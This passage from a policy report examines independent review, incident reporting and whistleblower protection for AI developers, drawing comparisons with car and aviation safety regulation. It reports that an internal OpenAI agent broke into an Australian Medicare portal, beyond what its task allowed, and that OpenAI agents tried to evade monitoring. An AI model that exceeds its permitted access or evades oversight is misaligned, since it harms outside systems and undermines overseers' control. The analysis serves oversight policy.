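METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under older agreements. In May, METR (2026) judged that one report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automating AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and imprecise questions.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement counts against the suspicion that METR says whatever its host wants to hear.

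A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, but outsiders can't check its reasoning because, as the study discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

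Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that withholding the details has a drawback. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that publishing them would give competitors a roadmap for going faster and so increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but a weaker one against showing them to a second group of reviewers bound by the same secrecy rules. Those reviewers could take the role of Gujarat's engineers and say whether they reached the same conclusion.

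### Audits required by law

A reviewer has little bargaining power when the review is voluntary. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release and got four, although under the evaluators' own standard at least 20 are often necessary. The law can set a minimum, but lawmakers have to answer the same six questions.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers, so NPR is also wrong to state that no law requires outside evaluation. An annual audit can examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety procedures and who has authority to delay a release. It is less useful for models, which may change several times between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically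 when those assumptions no longer hold. It also proposes combining periodic audits with fresh reviews after a major release or serious incident.

A law that lets developers choose and pay their auditors reproduces two features of Gujarat's old system. California's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register could expose auditors with a bad record, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

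SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI systems. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also make lenient certification more valuable to them. If a certifier wrongly certified a system, a person injured by it could face a harder lawsuit.

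*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by the economist and lawyer Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper ways to meet the target. The scheme works only if government can measure the outcome and withdraw licences, because otherwise regulators could cut costs by ignoring faults. Crashes per million miles could serve as the measure for driverless cars, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the risk that an AI model escapes human control.

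Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to audit the auditors, similar to the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

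Two federal bills from 2025 take very different approaches. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deployment, and would establish who can stop deployment. The VET AI Act would only have a government standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, to help them and companies agree on good practice.

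The EU's approach lies between these. Companies may sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are normally expected to have their riskiest models evaluated by outsiders. A company can go without this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The second exception could become common while evaluators are scarce. The EU's AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Those powers matter most after release, because the law does not require approval beforehand.

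Government institutes also remove the developer's control over reviewers' pay. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ public staff who test advanced models, often before release. But they depend on voluntary agreements for early access, and neither can block a model. A licensing law like the one Amodei has proposed could give such an institute that power.

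### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Public funding doesn't guarantee independence. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it doubted that the armed services were testing their own weapons strictly enough. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, and a major weapon normally can't enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. The office also oversees tests of autonomous weapons and other military AI.

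In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible because each armed service also has its own testers, but Congress set up a separate office because those testers belong to the services that want the weapons.

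The cuts left the office's legal powers intact but reduced the number of people who could read test plans, visit trials and notice when a service had made a test too easy. A government can therefore weaken an independent reviewer without changing the rules that make it independent. Multi-year funding or a minimum staff set in law would make this harder, though a legislature could still change the law.

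### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Independent review costs money, but delay may matter more to a developer. SecureBio had sixteen fewer business days with Astra than the standard recommends. Adding those days would have delayed the release by about three weeks unless OpenAI had started the review earlier. Reviewers already inside a company could begin during training and avoid much of that delay.

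Leaks are a real danger, because a reviewer with a powerful model's internal details would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

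Companies can reduce this risk without keeping reviewers out. METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware, and its colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its material. Secrecy becomes a problem when the protected information is also evidence of danger. A detail about training, for instance, could help a competitor and explain why a model deceives its users. Someone outside the company needs to see such details, even if the public does not.

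There are also too few qualified reviewers. METR and Redwood Research had so much material in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators' own report acknowledged the same weakness.

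Some protections make the shortage of experts worse. Barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once makes trade secrets safer, but the same experts then cover fewer companies. Excluding every firm with other AI business would rule out many large consultancies. A sensible compromise is to let experts with a conflict of interest advise on technical questions while people without one write the conclusions.

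### How companies can capture their auditors

A reviewer who takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment, but AI companies give it early access and free use of their models. It has disclosed that this encourages a "cordial relationship" with them. Without access to the most advanced models, an evaluator's work would lose much of its value.

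The Hugging Face investigation shows how a developer can affect an independent report. METR and Redwood initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that, apart from redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their decisions reflected a fear of discouraging developers from inviting reviewers after future accidents.

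Investigators understandably fear that a harsh report could mean no outside investigation next time. But this fear lets a developer influence the report's wording without threatening anyone. If the law required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, investigators would not need to be so cautious.

Commercial ties are a more familiar risk. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it reviews still has a conflict of interest.

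Gujarat's reform suggests a practical arrangement for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could draw each reviewer at random from a list of qualified organisations. Reviewers would then not depend on the companies they review for their next contract. A second team, with the same access to confidential evidence, would re-check a sample of reviews. With only a handful of qualified organisations, the draw would offer little variety at first, and someone would still have to keep the industry from influencing the list.

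## Disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

Outside reviewers usually see a system for a few weeks or months. To learn what goes wrong the rest of the time, regulators depend on company reports, accident investigations, and employees who speak up.

### What disclosure has to do

A disclosure can correct a mistaken safety assessment only if somebody records the event, gets the record to someone who can analyse it, supplies enough context to compare it with other events, and acts on the result. Each of these steps failed in at least one case described earlier.

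| Step | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Record the event | Nobody required Cruise to count how often its cars obstructed emergency crews |
| Reach someone able to analyse it | Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, but apparently did not tell the agency |
| Permit comparison | Most robotaxi companies report their crashes but not their driverless mileage |
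| Lead to action | FAA staff estimated that the 737 MAX's fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying |

Every step has to work, so small weaknesses add up. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Making one step perfect raises this to just 51%, so a law that only demands more reports may achieve little.

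### The 40% claim for Tesla's Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Williston, Florida, in a crash involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, it announced that Teslas had crashed almost 40% less often after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. It did not publish the crash counts or mileage behind the figure. Elon Musk promoted the finding, and a critic in The Drive argued that the finding ended any momentum towards regulating Autopilot.

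In February 2017, Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data behind the agency's safety claim about Tesla's Autosteer. NHTSA refused on the grounds that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The firm sued, a judge issued an opinion against the agency's position, and the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm published its re-analysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

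NHTSA divided the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by the miles driven, before and after Autosteer was installed. The calculated rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles to 0.81. But for most of the cars, Tesla had not supplied the mileage at which Autosteer was installed.

| Mileage data around installation | Cars | Crashes and miles before | Crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
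| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| One reading before and a higher one after | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after | 14,260 | 15 in none | 46 in 78.4 million |
| No reading; NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 in none | 32 in 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

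In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before installation but no miles. In the second row, it ignored the roughly 59 million miles driven between the two readings. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look higher, and this affected the "before" rate most.

The data could not support 40% or any other precise figure, because the result depends on how many of those 59 million miles came before installation. If none did, the crash rate fell by about half. If half did, it fell by about 21% rather than 39%. If all did, it rose by 17%.

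For the cars with exact readings, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer was dangerous. These cars were only 13% of the total, and a simple calculation from the crash counts gives a 95% interval of 4% to 143% for the increase. In the firm's own statistical model, cars driven further were less likely to crash, and the firm accepted that this odd result might mean that even this part of the data was unreliable. The comparison also covered all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on.

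Tesla replied that the firm had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 cars, which represented a tiny share of the miles its cars had driven by 2019. That is a fair objection to relying on the 59% rise, but it does not support the 40% fall. NHTSA was already calling its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018. After the re-analysis appeared, the agency told Autocar only that it was reviewing the report with interest. *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW* (Morgan, 2019) quotes a message from Peter Bishop, a software reliability specialist, who thought that if the analysis was correct, Autosteer made little or no difference to airbag crashes.

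The regulator had the data all along but misread it, and for nearly two years nobody else could check its work. A similar lawsuit would probably be harder to win today. In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency can withhold business information that a company keeps private and supplies on a promise of confidentiality, without showing that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

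### Crash reports and self-assessments

NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 made crash reporting mandatory for automated vehicles. It also covers driver-assistance systems like Autopilot if they were in use at any time during the 30 seconds before a crash. Senator Markey's office points out that the 30-second window matters because a driver may grab the wheel just before impact. Tesla's safety reports use a window of only five seconds.

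The agency relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed, and they can leave out a minor driverless crash if it injured nobody and caused less than about $1,000 of damage.

There is a good argument for not requiring reports of scrapes, since IIHS's researchers judged most of the crashes filed under the order too minor for a reasonable person to call the police. But the change means that reports from before and after June 2025 cannot be compared directly. If a company's reports fell after that date, it may have become safer, or it may have stopped reporting its smallest crashes.

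Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. Outsiders most need these parts to tell whether an update caused a fault or whether the car should have been on that road. Tesla routinely withheld them in the data published up to 2025, while Waymo generally left its descriptions readable, so IIHS could study them.

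Companies never learn of some crashes. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting depends on a mobile connection and on equipment that a severe crash can destroy. A company with better sensors and connections will therefore report more crashes than a competitor with the same safety record. Because of this, and because the order doesn't collect mileage data, the reports can reveal a particular fault or a cluster of similar crashes but can't be used to rank companies by safety.

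Since 2017, NHTSA has also invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments covering 12 topics, such as the design domain, cybersecurity and crash protection. The agency doesn't approve them, and a developer can describe a careful process without giving any test results. Uber published its first one eight months after the Tempe crash. The NTSB recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but the agency kept them voluntary.

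California's reports contain more facts, including the mileage that the federal order lacks. A company testing automated cars there has had to report any collision within ten days and to publish each year its test mileage and its "disengagements", the occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. But disengagements are a poor measure of safety. A company will look safer if it tells its drivers to take over later, or if it tests on empty suburban roads rather than downtown. Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety.

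In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific ones, including reports of cars that stop and cannot move. The new reports would be closer to the information San Francisco's fire department had wanted about Cruise.

### Investigators separate from the regulator

An accident investigation can explain a single event in far more detail than a crash report, but a regulator that investigates an accident may have to criticise its own decisions. For this reason, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974. The board has since criticised regulators, including over the Tempe crash and the door plug accident.

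The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. The board's findings of probable cause cannot serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to obstruct it.

Even so, the board relies on manufacturers for technical help. It admits them to investigations as "parties" if they agree not to publish information about the accident without its consent. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released details that suggested the driver was at fault. The board was still able to complete the investigation because it has legal power to demand evidence.

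Britain plans something similar for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to understand and reduce risks, and who will have no role in assigning blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises and seize evidence. But the transport secretary will both authorise the vehicles and appoint the inspectors, so the inspectors' independence will depend partly on how the department treats a report that criticises one of its authorisations.

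No comparable body investigates accidents with AI agents in the United States. METR and Redwood Research were able to examine the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them access. If OpenAI had refused, they could not have compelled it to cooperate.

### Reporting duties for AI developers

Laws on AI incidents are new, and they differ in their deadlines and in what they count as an incident.

| Rule | Deadline | Incidents covered |
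|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Broadly the same |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths and other serious harm |

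The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets the deadlines. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised yearly summaries. Other developers could learn from these summaries that a type of failure exists, but they probably won't learn enough to check their own systems for it.

The definitions leave large gaps. If an agent breaks into a computer system without physically hurting anyone, the incident may not meet California's definition. Much therefore still depends on what a company chooses to reveal. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that its agents' efforts to evade monitoring had gone further than the company had disclosed.

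### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

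| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

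The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the information it saw included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the agent had also found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and that weakness stayed open for 88 days.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, but the company could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later. It also wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for a day and a half.

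A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour limit by nearly four weeks. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't push a company to discover incidents. OpenAI found this one only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. To shorten that first period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

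The agency had its own reasons to keep the breach quiet, and its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publicise it without the other's consent. Delaying disclosure can protect a system until someone repairs it, but it can also spare officials embarrassment.

Australia's government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. They include compulsory reporting by a deadline that the government has not yet set, a new AI safety regulator, and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and conceded that they currently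 decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that a company hasn't reported. In 2024, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to better protect people who raise concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect reports of illegal conduct, so they help little when a dangerous practice is legal.

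California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks when they report a reasonable belief that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

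But the law protects only reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, not conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR. A federal trade secrets law has a similar limit. It lets people disclose secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to a non-profit. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act has applied since August 2026.

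Whistleblowers in the car industry are also eligible for rewards. Under US law, an employee or contractor of a vehicle manufacturer, parts supplier or dealership who reveals a serious defect can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties if those penalties exceed $1 million. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Such a reward can make up for a lost career, but only if the regulator has the power to impose large penalties.

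### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of it.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to that kind of contact, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

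OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that the company suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Security staff examined the employees' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher.

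Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers also denied being the source of a press report about new model designs, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. One of the employees' fears has not come true, because OpenAI included METR in the evaluator programme it announced in November.

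OpenAI's policy lets staff approach regulators, police and legislators without telling the company, but forbids unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026). Neither rule clearly covers outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who has to explain an incident to one may not know how much they can say without breaching the policy. An unexplained dismissal makes silence the safest choice, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissal.

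Clear rules, set in advance, about what staff may share with outside evaluators would help. Anthropic has said that its staff should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. A company could also let an independent person review the evidence before it dismisses a safety employee over contact with an evaluator. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. Their letter has no legal force.

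### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

American agencies normally have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a rule. This could lead to information capture if companies supplied most of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea using 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

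Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

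That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but the study did not measure influence. A comment with no citations may contain test data that only the company has, and a website may host a detailed technical report. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, where a company could put extensive technical material. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies can also lobby officials and meet them privately without filing a public comment.

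Of the 779 commenters, 38 organisations of several kinds made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. An agency could ask commenters to mark such citations so that its staff know which evidence most needs an independent check.

### Secrecy, overload and the incentive not to look

Companies have legitimate secrets, but most incident reports don't need to contain them. A regulator can publish the date, place, harm, software version and mileage while keeping source code and model designs confidential. The Autosteer case suggests that a company claiming competitive harm should explain how a competitor would use the particular figure. In that case, it is hard to see how odometer readings would have helped a rival carmaker.

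Security is a better reason for delay. Publishing a weakness before anyone fixes it invites attacks, so security researchers commonly warn the affected organisation first and publish later, often after 90 days. The same practice would suit AI incidents, as long as the warning goes out immediately and the publication date doesn't depend on the company's consent.

Too many reports can also hide the important ones. OpenAI said in the autumn that it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, though not all of their systems had been compromised, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*. A standard form helps staff sort reports by severity and search for repeated faults. A higher threshold for urgent notice also helps, with minor events going into a periodic summary that still lets someone spot patterns.

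The hardest problem is that a duty to report what one finds can discourage looking. Suppose a search of old records costs c and would reveal an incident that costs f to report, in penalties and bad publicity. If the company doesn't search, there is a chance q that the incident comes out anyway, at a cost L. On financial grounds alone, the company will search only if

c + f < q × L

If the search costs $300,000, reporting costs $2 million, and an unreported incident has a 10% chance of emerging and costing $10 million, the company saves $1.3 million on average by not looking. If prompt reporting avoids most penalties and so costs only $500,000, searching is cheaper by $200,000 on average.

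Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report unsafe events to a confidential system run by NASA. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI developers would need the same exceptions. It would also need to require developers to keep records of what their agents do, because they can't search deleted logs for unsafe events.
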